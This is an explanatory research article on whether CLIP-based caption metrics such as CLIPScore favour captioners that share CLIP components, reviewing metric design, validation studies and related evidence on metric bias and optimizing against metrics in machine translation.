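# Whether CLIP-based image captioning metrics share the biases of the models they score

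## What CLIP-based caption scoring is, and what it would mean for it to be biased

Image captioning is the task of automatically describing an image in text. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, a survey by Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), describes the typical captioning model, or captioner, as an image encoder that turns the image into vectors and a language model that turns those vectors into words. To compare the quality of captioners' output, the field mostly relies on automatic metrics, because asking humans to rate thousands of captions is slow and expensive.

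Since 2021 a popular family of these metrics has used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that measures how well a text fits an image. Many captioners also contain CLIP or were trained using it. When such a captioner gets a high score, its captions may be good, or the captioner and the metric may miss the same errors.

### Scoring with references and without

The older metrics compare a machine's caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same image. COCO, the standard dataset, has five references per image. BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures what share of the caption's word sequences also occur in the references and penalizes captions that are too short. CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to measure agreement with a consensus of human descriptions, also compares word sequences but gives more weight to the rarer, more informative ones.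 SPICE, from Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), parses the caption and the references into objects, attributes and relations and measures how closely the two sets match. None of the three uses the image itself.

Word overlap can be a poor measure of whether two captions mean the same thing. Anderson and colleagues give the example of two human captions for one COCO photo, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it". They mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so if one were the reference, the other would get a BLEU score of zero. Captions with different meanings can also overlap heavily, as when one about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field both contain "standing on top of a".

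Scoring captions against references also favors those written in the references' style, so CLIP-based scoring did not replace a neutral metric. In Sarto and colleagues' tests on COCO, short captions from LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose multimodal language model, got a CIDEr of 69.6, while its long descriptions got 0.3. Human captions, each compared with other people's captions of the same image, got 87.6, far below the 146.0 of BLIP-2, a captioner that its developers had tuned on COCO. The human captions had one fewer reference to match, which lowers their score slightly.

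A reference-free metric needs only the image and the caption. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the best-known one, points out that people also judge captions by looking at the picture and reading the text.

### How CLIP learned to match images and texts

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Image and text embeddings contain the same number of values (512 in the version that CLIPScore uses), so they can be compared by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

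Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To get broad coverage they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of N image-text pairs. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768.
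2. Run every image through the image encoder and every text through the text encoder, and scale all the embeddings to length one.
3. Compute the cosine of every image with every text. This fills an N × N grid, in which the N cells on the diagonal are the real pairs and the other N² − N (more than a billion, at this batch size) are mismatches.
4. Multiply the grid by a scale factor, which CLIP also learns, and convert each row into probabilities. For each image there is now a probability that its true text is the right one out of the N on offer. Do the same down each column, for each text.
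5. Adjust the weights of both encoders so that the true pairs get higher probabilities.

Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, write out the loss, the quantity that training lowers. Its building block is the probability that image i gives to its true text:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(k\,s_{ii})}{\exp(k\,s_{i1}) + \exp(k\,s_{i2}) + \dots + \exp(k\,s_{iN})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of image i with text j, and k is the scale factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The probability of the true image for each text is computed in the same way, with the sum running over the images. The loss is the average of −log p over all N images and all N texts, so it falls as the true pairs become more probable. When k is 100, a text whose cosine with an image is 0.01 higher than another text's gets e¹, or about 2.7, times the probability of being the right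 match. If its cosine is 0.1 higher, it gets about 22,000 times the probability.

This loss depends only on how the cosines in the grid compare with each other. Adding the same amount to all of them would leave it unchanged, so a cosine of 0.30 has no fixed meaning on its own. The loss also rewards the encoders only for recording what separates a text from the others in the batch. For a photo of a dog chasing a cat, a random batch of web texts will almost never contain both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", so an encoder that records "dog, cat, chasing" and ignores the order has almost the same loss. This may explain why, as *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) describes, CLIP-based metrics often treat a caption as a bag of words and can give it a higher score when keywords are repeated or phrases are shuffled.

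### CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore

CLIPScore takes CLIP as it is, with no further training. Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, embed it as **c**, embed the image as **v**, and compute

$$\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0)$$

A caption whose cosine with its image is 0.30 scores 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 makes scores easier to read by stretching that range to roughly 0 to 1, without changing how captions rank. A cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1. They never saw a negative cosine, so the cut-off at zero is a precaution. A captioner's score is the average over all its captions.

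Those averages are close together. In the comparison by Sarto and colleagues, CLIPScore ranges from 0.715 for Show and Tell, a captioner from 2015, to 0.832 for the long descriptions of Llama 3.2. Dividing by 2.5 gives cosines from 0.286 to 0.333. The human captions and five captioners, including BLIP-2, all score between 0.782 and 0.788, so a bias of a few thousandths in the cosine would be enough to reorder them.

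RefCLIPScore is the variant for cases where references exist. It embeds each reference **r** with CLIP's text encoder, finds the one closest to the caption, and takes the harmonic mean of that cosine and the CLIPScore:

$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \text{H-Mean}\left(\text{CLIPScore}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\ \max\left(\max_{\mathbf{r}} \cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{r}),\,0\right)\right)$$

If the caption above has a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the nearest reference, its RefCLIPScore is 2 × 0.75 × 0.85 / (0.75 + 0.85), or about 0.80. The references add human writing, but the comparison with them still depends on CLIP because it uses CLIP's text encoder.

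CLIPScore became popular because it agreed with human ratings better than BLEU, CIDEr or SPICE on several standard datasets. Later metrics based on it include PAC-S, which fine-tunes CLIP on cleaner captions and then scores in much the same way.

### How an evaluator and a captioner can be connected

Here, an evaluator is any metric or judge model that assigns the score. It can be related to the captioner it scores in several ways.

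The loosest connection is similar training data. A captioner and CLIP may both have learned from image-text pairs off the web, with the same gaps and habits of description. Language models used as judges raise the same worry. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) suggest that models with common architecture or training data may share an "evaluation lens". In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found signs of this among multimodal models that grade captions. They suspect the cause is overlapping training data and reused components, but add that nobody outside the companies can check this for proprietary models.

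A captioner and a CLIP-based metric are more closely tied when they share an image encoder. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes a captioner that connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, and in one version that encoder is CLIP's ViT-L/14. In that version, the language model receives information about the picture only through a CLIP encoder.

CLIP can also pick or steer the captions. For BLIP-2's training data, an earlier captioner wrote synthetic captions for web images, CLIP ranked these together with the original web text, and the developers kept the top two per image. A captioning system can likewise generate several candidates and output the one that CLIP scores highest.

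A captioner and a CLIP-based metric are most closely tied when the metric's score is the reward used to train the captioner. In reinforcement learning, the captioner writes a caption, the metric scores it, and an update makes high-scoring captions more likely. Hessel and colleagues listed this as promising future work in the paper that proposed CLIPScore as an evaluation metric. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) built *L-CLIPScore*, a score from a compressed CLIP, both to judge captions and to train captioners. Training on it alone failed, so they had to combine it with a word-overlap metric.

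One captioner can have several of these ties. BLIP-2 has at least two, but it doesn't use exactly the same CLIP model as CLIPScore. The standard version of CLIPScore uses ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the ViT-L/14 in BLIP-2. Radford and colleagues trained both models in the same series by the same method, but their weights differ. How much such related models make the same mistakes has to be measured and can't be inferred from the fact that both are CLIP models.

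### What "inheriting" a bias could mean

CLIPScore does not literally inherit the biases of the model it scores, though people sometimes describe the worry that way. CLIP's weights stay fixed during scoring, even if it grades a million captions from a biased captioner. Influence can run from CLIP to the captioner, or from a common source to both. That leaves three possibilities, all of which can be illustrated with the dog chasing the cat.

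The metric may have a bias of its own from pretraining. If CLIP largely ignores word order, "a cat chasing a dog" scores about as well as the correct caption, "a dog chasing a cat", whichever captioner wrote it. Hessel and colleagues acknowledge that metrics like theirs reflect the biases of the pretraining data, and they cite work in which CLIP misclassified images of men into crime-related categories. This kind of bias doesn't depend on any connection between CLIP and a captioner, but it still distorts comparisons whenever one captioner more often makes mistakes that CLIP overlooks.

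The metric and the captioner may also share a bias because it comes from a common source. Suppose CLIP's image encoder captures only weakly who is chasing whom. A captioner that uses this encoder will sometimes swap the two roles, and CLIPScore, which uses the same encoder, will not penalise the mistake. The two share a blind spot, so the captioner's errors fall where CLIPScore is weakest. An unrelated captioner's errors would be more spread out, and CLIPScore would catch more of them.

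Finally, the captioner may acquire the metric's bias by optimising for it. If CLIPScore is the reward and does not depend on word order, a captioner that starts out ordering words correctly may lose that skill in training. If repeating keywords raises the score, training will produce repeated keywords. In 2016, Anderson and colleagues warned that algorithms tuned to the metric they had proposed could raise their scores while the scores stopped reflecting human judgment.

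All three can be true at once, and in practice the last requires the first, since a captioner can only pick up a bias that the metric already has. Each has a different remedy. If CLIP itself is flawed, the metric needs to be improved, whichever captioners are being compared. If the metric and the captioner share a source of bias, the evaluator needs to come from a different source. If the captioner has drifted toward the metric, it needs a different reward.

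### A simple model of the score

A small equation helps to keep these things apart. For captioner i and evaluator j,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \text{strictness}_j + \text{quality}_i + \text{preference bias}_{ij}$$

Strictness is a constant for each evaluator, with a lower value for harsher evaluators. Quality depends only on the captioner, so it is the same for every evaluator. Preference bias is the part of an evaluator's score for a particular captioner that neither strictness nor quality explains. It is called self-preference bias when the evaluator and captioner are the same model.

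Separating a rater's severity from the quality of the work is an idea from measurement theory. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a standard model of this kind, in which the log-odds of the next higher rating equal the quality of a text minus the rater's severity and terms for the rating scale. The preference term follows Spiliopoulou and colleagues, whose regression has one bonus for a judge's own outputs and another for outputs from the same model family. They also let judges differ in how closely they track quality, which the equation above leaves out for simplicity. In their example, a judge's score is 0.8 times the true quality, plus 0.25 if the work is its own. If two answers both have a quality of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

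Now suppose that CLIPScore gives a CLIP-based captioner 0.80 and an unrelated one 0.76. Strictness doesn't affect the gap, because the same evaluator scored both. The gap of 0.04 is the difference in quality plus the difference in preference bias, and the two scores alone aren't enough to separate them. The gap could be all quality or all bias, or the CLIP-based captioner could even be worse by 0.02 and have a bias of 0.06 in its favor.

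Collecting more scores does not fix this. Ten captioners and five evaluators yield 50 scores, but the equation then has 50 preference terms, ten qualities and five levels of strictness to estimate. Separating them requires either outside information, such as human ratings, or an assumption, such as that the biases of many evaluators average out.

The preference term is a residual, so it doesn't identify its own cause. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that if a judge rates long answers higher than people do, their method can count this as a bias toward or against the judge's own answers, depending on how long those answers tend to be. Similarly, if CLIPScore overrates some style of writing, every captioner with that style gets a positive preference term, including captioners with no connection to CLIP. Attributing the bias to a connection with CLIP requires showing that it is larger for captioners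 that have the connection, with style held equal.

### Better captions or a friendlier judge

The main obstacle to showing this bias is that CLIP's features also improve captioning. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) tests the same captioning architecture with image encoders trained on ImageNet, a dataset of images with category labels, and with CLIP encoders of the matching type. CLIP's features raised CIDEr by 9.1 points with the smaller encoder (ResNet50) and 9.2 with the larger (ResNet101), and SPICE by 1.5 points with both. CIDEr and SPICE do not use CLIP, so a metric's bias toward CLIP cannot explain those gains. A captioner with one of these CLIP encoders should therefore get a higher CLIPScore than its ImageNet counterpart even if CLIPScore were unbiased, and anyone who simply compared CLIP-based captioners with the rest would count that improvement as bias.

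In the same experiments, however, one of CLIP's Vision Transformer encoders, ViT-B, did much worse than the other encoders, so using CLIP does not guarantee better captions either.

Research on language models as judges ran into the same difficulty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model which always picks its own answer over a much weaker rival's may be right every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that when strong models favoured their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models still chose them more often than weak models chose their own wrong answers.

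## What the original tests of CLIPScore could and could not show

Hessel and colleagues published CLIPScore in November 2021 with many tests. Most measured whether CLIPScore ranks captions the way people do, and on the datasets of the time it usually matched human judgments better than older metrics did. But the tests included no captioner known to be built on CLIP, so they provide almost no evidence on whether CLIPScore favors such captioners.

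### Agreement with people on single captions

In Flickr8K-Expert, experts graded 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors), with three grades per pair. Hessel and colleagues measured agreement between each metric and the raters with Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of captions that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, here multiplied by 100. CLIPScore reached 51.2, against 44.9 for SPICE and 43.9 for CIDEr. Without ties, 51.2 would mean the same order for about 76 of every 100 pairs of captions. *Polos* (Wada, Kaneda and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of about 73 among the human judgments themselves.

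CLIPScore's lead was larger on Composite, a set of about 12,000 human judgments on photos from COCO and two Flickr collections. It scored 53.8 there, compared with 40.3 for SPICE and 37.7 for CIDEr. Older metrics that used both the image and the references came much closer. The best, ViLBERTScore, scored 52.4 on Composite and 50.1 on Flickr8K-Expert.

Small choices in the calculation can change these figures by more than the difference between metrics. SPICE's tau is 44.9 when the three grades of each caption are counted separately, but 52.9 when they are averaged first. Averaging raises the figures for other metrics too. Tau values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

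Another dataset, Pascal-50S, has 4,000 pairs of captions, split evenly among four categories. The metric is right about a pair if it gives the higher score to the caption that most of 48 annotators chose as better. The table gives the percentage of pairs it got right.

| Pair | CLIPScore | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct human captions | 56.5 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| Two human captions, one of them wrong | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
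| One human caption, one machine caption | 96.4 | 90.5 | 86.7 |
| Two machine captions | 70.4 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

When both captions were correct and human-written, CLIPScore did little better than chance. But the annotators saw a reference caption instead of the image, which favors metrics that compare captions with references. These figures are also corrections of the paper's original results, which used a smaller set of 11 judgments per pair. CLIPScore did better on that set, scoring 77.3% on pairs of machine captions.

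The FOIL test measures how often a metric scores a human caption from COCO above a copy in which one noun phrase is wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". Across 32,000 images, CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. CIDEr did so 82.5% of the time with one reference caption and 90.6% with four.

Only one test ranked whole captioning systems, using 12 from the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. People had judged how often each system's captions were at least as good as a human's and how often they passed for human. CLIPScore's Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was .59 with the first measure and .63 with the second. Hessel and colleagues put little weight on this result because two of the 12 systems had submitted identical captions, and with so few data points a metric can correlate well by chance. To show this, they simulated a metric that gives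 systems random scores and kept the best of ten runs. They report an average correlation of .91 for it. That looks too high, since the best of ten random runs should average about .46, but even .46 is not far below .59.

Hessel and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of metrics that explains the human ratings. On both Flickr8K-Expert and Composite, CLIPScore (or its variant with references) was the first metric selected, but other metrics still added information. They therefore advised reporting at least one metric that uses the image, such as CLIPScore, and a strong metric that uses only references, such as SPICE.

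### The test on 250 unpublished photographs

CLIP's training data might have included the test images. If so, CLIPScore could match human ratings because CLIP had memorized those images, and it would match the ratings less closely on new images.

Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that nobody had posted online. The photos showed typical Flickr subjects, such as animals, city streets and nature scenes. Each photo got two machine captions, one from Microsoft's commercial captioning service and one from a 2018 research model trained to maximize CIDEr. Three of the researchers independently chose the more accurate caption for each photo.

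For 86% of the photos, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most human judges chose. Agreement between the judges was 93%. Always picking the shorter caption would have matched the majority's choice 72% of the time.

According to a footnote in the paper, the raters preferred Microsoft's caption 81% of the time, so always picking that caption is a tougher baseline. CLIPScore's 86% beat it by only about five points, and with 250 photos, that 86% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

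The result is still decent evidence that CLIPScore works on images CLIP has not seen, although Hessel and colleagues say it can't definitively rule out memorization. It doesn't address preference bias, because a weakness shared by the metric and the captioning model would affect new photos too. For example, an encoder that is bad at distinguishing who is chasing whom will be just as bad at it on new photos.

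The test could even have rewarded a bias. Microsoft's captions were usually better, so a metric that favored Microsoft's captioner for reasons unrelated to quality would have agreed with the raters more often than its ability to judge quality would explain.

### Which captioners the tests covered

Testing for a bias toward CLIP-based captioners requires human ratings of some captioners that use CLIP and some that don't. The 2021 tests included plenty that didn't use CLIP, but at most one that did. The COCO challenge systems and the Composite dataset date from 2015, Pascal-50S is about as old, and the research model in the photograph test is from 2018, all before OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. Microsoft's service may be the exception, because Hessel and colleagues do not say what it was built from. They could hardly have included many CLIP-based captioners, because the first ones were only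 just appearing.

Several of the tests did not involve a captioning model. As Wada and colleagues point out, the Flickr8K datasets contain only human captions. A retrieval system picked the candidates from captions that people had written for the dataset's images, and most of them got low ratings. The 51.2 on Flickr8K-Expert therefore mostly shows that CLIPScore can tell a caption that fits a photo from one written for a different photo, which is very close to what OpenAI trained CLIP to do. People also wrote the FOIL captions, apart from the changed noun.

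Even if the datasets had included CLIP-based captioners, Kendall's tau over single captions would have been a poor way to find the bias. Single captions' scores differ by tenths, but captioners' average scores can differ by thousandths, as they did in Sarto and colleagues' COCO comparison. A bonus of 0.01 on every caption from one captioner could therefore move that captioner above several others, but it would reverse the order of few pairs of single captions, so tau would hardly change. This means a metric can agree well with people on single captions and still rank captioners wrongly.

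The Pascal-50S results are evidence against a separate concern, that CLIPScore favors machine-written text in general. In pairs with one human and one machine caption, it gave the higher score to the caption people preferred 96.4% of the time. It made fewer mistakes on these pairs than CIDEr, whereas a strong bias toward machine text would have led it to make more.

But that evidence is limited. Many of these pairs were easy, since even BLEU got 84.9% of them right, and a small scoring bonus for machine text wouldn't change the outcome of an easy pair. The captioners were also much weaker than today's, whose captions get about the same CLIPScore as human ones.

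### A preference for literal captions

Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore gives higher scores to some styles of caption than to others. One of their case studies used a dataset of "personality captions", which people wrote about images in the spirit of a given trait, such as dramatic or sympathetic. Across 2,400 pairs of a personality caption and a traditional one, people found the personality caption more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore gave the traditional caption the higher score 80% of the time. Changing the words placed in front of the caption, for example to mention the personality, did not fix this.

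This isn't exactly a mistake, because the raters were choosing the more engaging caption and CLIPScore is supposed to measure how well a text fits an image. But when one captioner describes images plainly and another writes livelier captions that are just as accurate, CLIPScore will probably give the plain one a higher score, whether or not either is connected to CLIP. In the model of the score from the previous section, every captioner that writes plainly gets a positive preference term.

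When both captions expressed a personality, CLIPScore matched people's choice between two captioners 57% of the time, no better than a rule based on length alone. The reference-based metrics did worse, at 51% to 53%.

CLIPScore also did badly on captions for news photos, which usually name people or places that a reader can't confirm from the image. It agreed with human judgments 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. METEOR, an older metric that aligns a caption's words with those of a reference, agreed 93% of the time. In one case CLIPScore gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while annotators preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The newspaper's own caption said the home was on a tour by the Junior League, which nothing in the picture shows.

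The 28-point gap somewhat exaggerates CLIPScore's weakness, because the annotators had to choose the caption closer to the newspaper's own, which is nearly what METEOR computes. Still, Hessel and colleagues advised against reference-free evaluation for news captions.

The result was the opposite for alt text, the image descriptions that Twitter users can attach for blind readers. CLIPScore had a tau of 48.4 against 2,800 expert ratings of usefulness, while a baseline that used only length got 25. The best metric that used only references got 15, probably because the only available references were the tweets, which often don't describe the image.

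### Agreement with people on newer captioners

The 2021 figures are now mostly of historical interest. Two datasets from 2024 contain human ratings of much better captioners. Wada and colleagues built one of them, Polaris, from 131,020 judgments by 550 people on captions from ten models dating from 2015 to 2023. The models include two versions of BLIP-2, as well as GIT and OFA, both from 2022. The images come from COCO and from nocaps, which shows a wider variety of objects. About eight people rated each caption on a five-point scale, taking into account its fluency, its relevance and how fully it described the image.

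*DENEB* (Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura, 2024) extended this to Nebula, which uses the same ten captioners but has 32,978 images, each with one rated caption. The table compares Kendall's tau on the older and newer datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the captions | CLIPScore | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | People | 51.2 | 43.9 | 44.9 |
| Composite | People and early captioners | 53.8 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
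| Polaris | Ten captioners, 2015 to 2023 | 52.3 | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Nebula | The same ten captioners | 46.9 | 48.1 | 44.0 |

CLIPScore led CIDEr by 7 points on Flickr8K-Expert and 16 on Composite, but it led by only 0.2 on Polaris and was slightly behind on Nebula. More recently, *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reported the same order on Nebula, with 47.9 for CLIPScore and 48.8 for CIDEr.

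One possible reason is that CLIPScore is best at catching captions that are wrong about the main objects, and modern captioners make fewer such mistakes. Wada and colleagues found that metrics of this family often overrate captions that mention the prominent objects but leave out important details. CIDEr may also have benefited because the Nebula annotators judged each caption against the references as well as the image.

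A preference bias could also slightly lower CLIPScore's agreement with people. BLIP-2 can use a CLIP image encoder, so CLIPScore might rate its captions too highly. But the published figures pool all ten captioners into one correlation, so they can't be used to tell whether CLIPScore's errors favor any particular captioner.

Some of CLIPScore's errors are large. For one Nebula image of a person running along a beach with a kite, a captioner wrote "a little boy playing with a tennis racket on the beach". People gave this caption the lowest possible rating, but its CLIPScore was 0.55. An accurate caption of a bride and groom cutting their cake got the highest human rating and a CLIPScore of 0.59. The DENEB paper uses these examples to promote its own metric, so they aren't typical, but they show how close the CLIPScores of a bad caption and a good one can be.

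Newer metrics agree with people better than CLIPScore does. In the RIGEL comparison, the best reference-free metric is RIGEL itself, a multimodal language model trained on human ratings. It scores 55.1 on Nebula and 98.7% on FOIL.

In the BEiTScore paper, Gomes and colleagues report that CLIPScore gets 52.9 on Polaris and 47.8 on Nebula. The larger version of their own metric gets 63.2 and 56.7, but it had an advantage because they trained it on other ratings from the same two datasets. FLEUR, which prompts a general multimodal model to grade captions, gets 58.4 and 52.7.

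Part of CLIPScore's weakness comes from its old, small encoder. Gomes and colleagues' study of multilingual captioning kept the CLIPScore formula but tried other CLIP models. With a larger model that Apple trained on 5 billion image-text pairs, tau rose from 51.5 to 56.6 on Flickr8K-Expert and from 67.1 to 74.4 on VICR, a newer set of human caption ratings. Switching to OpenAI's own larger model, ViT-L/14, helps much less on modern captions, adding 0.3 points on Polaris and 1.0 on Nebula in the BEiTScore paper.

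CLIPScore does much worse on the long descriptions that multimodal language models write. In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) collected 32,246 human judgments of captions from ten models, averaging over 100 words per caption. On one of their two test sets, CLIPScore had a tau of 24.5 with ratings of how fully a caption described the image, and 18.6 with ratings of whether its content was correct. Human performance was 56.1 and 46.6.

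One cause is that CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so CLIPScore ignores the rest of a longer caption. The BEiTScore paper tests long captions whose only error comes after that point. CLIPScore gives the right and wrong versions the same score every time, so its accuracy is zero. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores avoids the limit, but on the same VELA test set it lowered the tau for completeness from 24.5 to −8.6.

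## The argument that a reference-free metric favours models like itself

The early tests of CLIPScore included almost no CLIP-based captioners, so they could not show whether the metric favors them. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue on theoretical grounds that every reference-free metric must favor the output of models similar to its own. They tested this only on machine translation and summarization, but they intend the argument to cover any task, and they list CLIPScore as a reference-free metric.

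### How a metric becomes a text generator

A translation model can score any output y for an input x, usually by the probability it assigns to y. To produce a translation, a search procedure looks for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also needs only the input and the output. Deutsch and colleagues build their argument on this likeness:

1. Because the metric takes the same inputs as a generation model's scoring function, it can replace that function. With a search procedure added, the metric becomes a text generator.
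2. For every input, some output gets the highest score the metric can give:

$$\hat{y}_M = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

3. A system that always produced this output would equal or beat every other system on the metric, whatever the quality of its text.
4. The more another system's outputs resemble the highest-scoring output, the higher that system scores. If its text is better than the highest-scoring output, the differences count against it.

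Reference-based metrics differ at the first step, because they also need a human reference, which the system doesn't have while it is writing.

The first three steps are true almost by definition, but they don't establish a bias. They would hold even for a perfect metric that matched the average rating of a large panel of people, since that metric would have a highest-scoring output too. The argument for bias depends on the claim about resemblance, which doesn't follow from the other steps. A function can have a maximum without its value depending on the distance from that maximum, just as you can't work out how far a town is from Mount Everest from its altitude. Deutsch and colleagues call the resemblance claim intuitive and then test it.

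### The experiments on translation and summarization

They used three metrics. Prism-src, from *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020), is the average log-probability that a multilingual translation model gives to each token of a translation. COMET-QE is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality. QuestEval generates questions from a document and from its summary, and checks how many can be answered correctly using the other text.

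The translations came from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, with 10 to 20 systems in each of 18 language pairs. The news summaries came from two collections, covering 16 and 25 models.

For each metric, Deutsch and colleagues searched for outputs with very high scores. For Prism-src, they had its translation model translate the text. For COMET-QE, they reranked candidates from Facebook's 2019 competition entry, keeping the one that COMET-QE scored highest. For QuestEval, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the sentence from the document that raised the score most.

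In every test, these outputs scored higher on the targeted metric than any real system. From German to English, reranking reached a COMET-QE score of 0.478, while the best competitor had 0.347. But on metrics that compare the text with human references, the same outputs were often average or worse. Prism-src, for example, mistranslated a German sentence that says a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat, and Prism-src's translation was that he "has only one powerful cat". This got a much better Prism-src score (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6).

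Deutsch and colleagues considered new human ratings too expensive, so they judged these outputs with reference-based metrics instead. The evidence that the high-scoring outputs were mediocre therefore depends on metrics that have their own biases.

The metrics often scored human references below machine outputs. Prism-src scored all but one of the German-to-English systems above the human translations, and QuestEval scored nearly all the summarization models above the human summaries. COMET-QE did this less often. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that Prism-src and QuestEval contain models trained on the same kind of data as the systems they score, whereas COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

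The most direct test of the resemblance claim comes from Deutsch and colleagues, who used each metric's highest-scoring output as a pseudo-reference, a machine text that replaces a human reference. They measured how similar each system's outputs were to the pseudo-references and correlated this similarity with the system's score on the reference-free metric. The average correlation was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. Other similarity measures gave somewhat weaker correlations on average.

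These numbers are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because good translations of the same sentence tend to resemble each other. A system's similarity to any decent translation therefore partly measures its quality. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on data from the same competition, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, had an average correlation of 0.91 with human ratings. A metric that reproduced the human ratings exactly would therefore have the same average correlation with similarity to one particular text. Showing bias would require the metric's scores to correlate more strongly with similarity to its own output than with similarity to an equally good translation from another source.

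### When resemblance does harm

Agrawal and colleagues had already tested whether Prism-src ranks systems similar to its own model too high. They had a larger version of that model translate the test texts, and used BLEU to measure how close each competing system's output was to these translations. For each language pair, they took the closest and the farthest system and compared the metric's ranking of them with the human ranking. A biased metric would place the closest system too high and the farthest too low. Prism-src made mistakes in both directions, so they found no evidence of a strong bias.

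This was a modest test, with only two systems per language pair. Agrawal and colleagues also explain that their model had learned from many languages at once and that its translations were unlike those of most competitors. This limits what the test can show, because perhaps no system was similar enough to their model to benefit.

They also found that a metric can be used to evaluate systems that translate better than its own model. Their model's translations had only about average BLEU scores among the competing systems. Yet among 885 pairs of systems that people had clearly separated, the metric put 88% in the right order with a significant difference in score, compared with 87% for BLEU. It also put more pairs clearly in the wrong order, 61 compared with 37 for BLEU.

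Thompson and Post's results fit the argument better. Comparing each translation with the human reference instead of the source text improved their model's judgments in every language pair except the only one where the model translated better than the best competitor. They concluded that the reference helps the metric mainly with systems stronger than its own model.

In their reply to Agrawal and colleagues, Deutsch and colleagues say that the high correlations do show a bias, and that the earlier study only failed to find harm to the rankings. The two findings are compatible, because favoring similar outputs is harmful only when a more similar output isn't a better one. Suppose Prism-src's model translates *Kater* as "cat", and a translation system starts to do the same. Its output becomes more similar to the model's but gets worse, so the increase in its score is undeserved, and only undeserved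 increases count as preference bias. If the system instead fixes an error in a sentence that the model translates correctly, its output also becomes more similar to the model's, but it deserves the higher score.

### Later tests, some with human ratings

Two years later Deutsch helped to supply the missing human ratings. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to produce 128 translations of each text, then used various metrics separately to pick the best one. Raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. As a baseline, they also judged the model's ordinary output, produced by picking the most probable word at each step.

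Picking translations with MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric, cut the average error score on that metric from 1.16 to 0.35. Six other neural metrics also scored these translations above the ordinary output, but human raters found them worse. In general, the raters judged translations picked by a single metric to be no better than the ordinary output. They judged those picked by a large group of metrics to be better, probably because different metrics make different mistakes. In one example, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet, but two of the metrics picked a fluent translation that says the seller doesn't have it in stock.

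This is good evidence that a system can raise its score on a metric by optimizing for it, without getting better. It also shows that a related metric is a poor check. In captioning, PAC-S would therefore be a weak check on CLIPScore results, since it is a fine-tuned CLIP. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the WMT organizers warned that their automatic rankings might favor systems that rerank their outputs with metrics.

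A metric can also influence a system when it is used to select the system's training data. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a small language model to translate, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version got random examples, and each of the others got the examples that a different reference-free metric scored highest. From English to Chinese, each version trained on selected data had the best score of any version on the metric that selected its data. But these versions also beat the random one on almost every metric, so the selection probably improved the translations too, and the scores alone don't show how much of each gain was real. BLIP-2's developers similarly used CLIP to select training captions.

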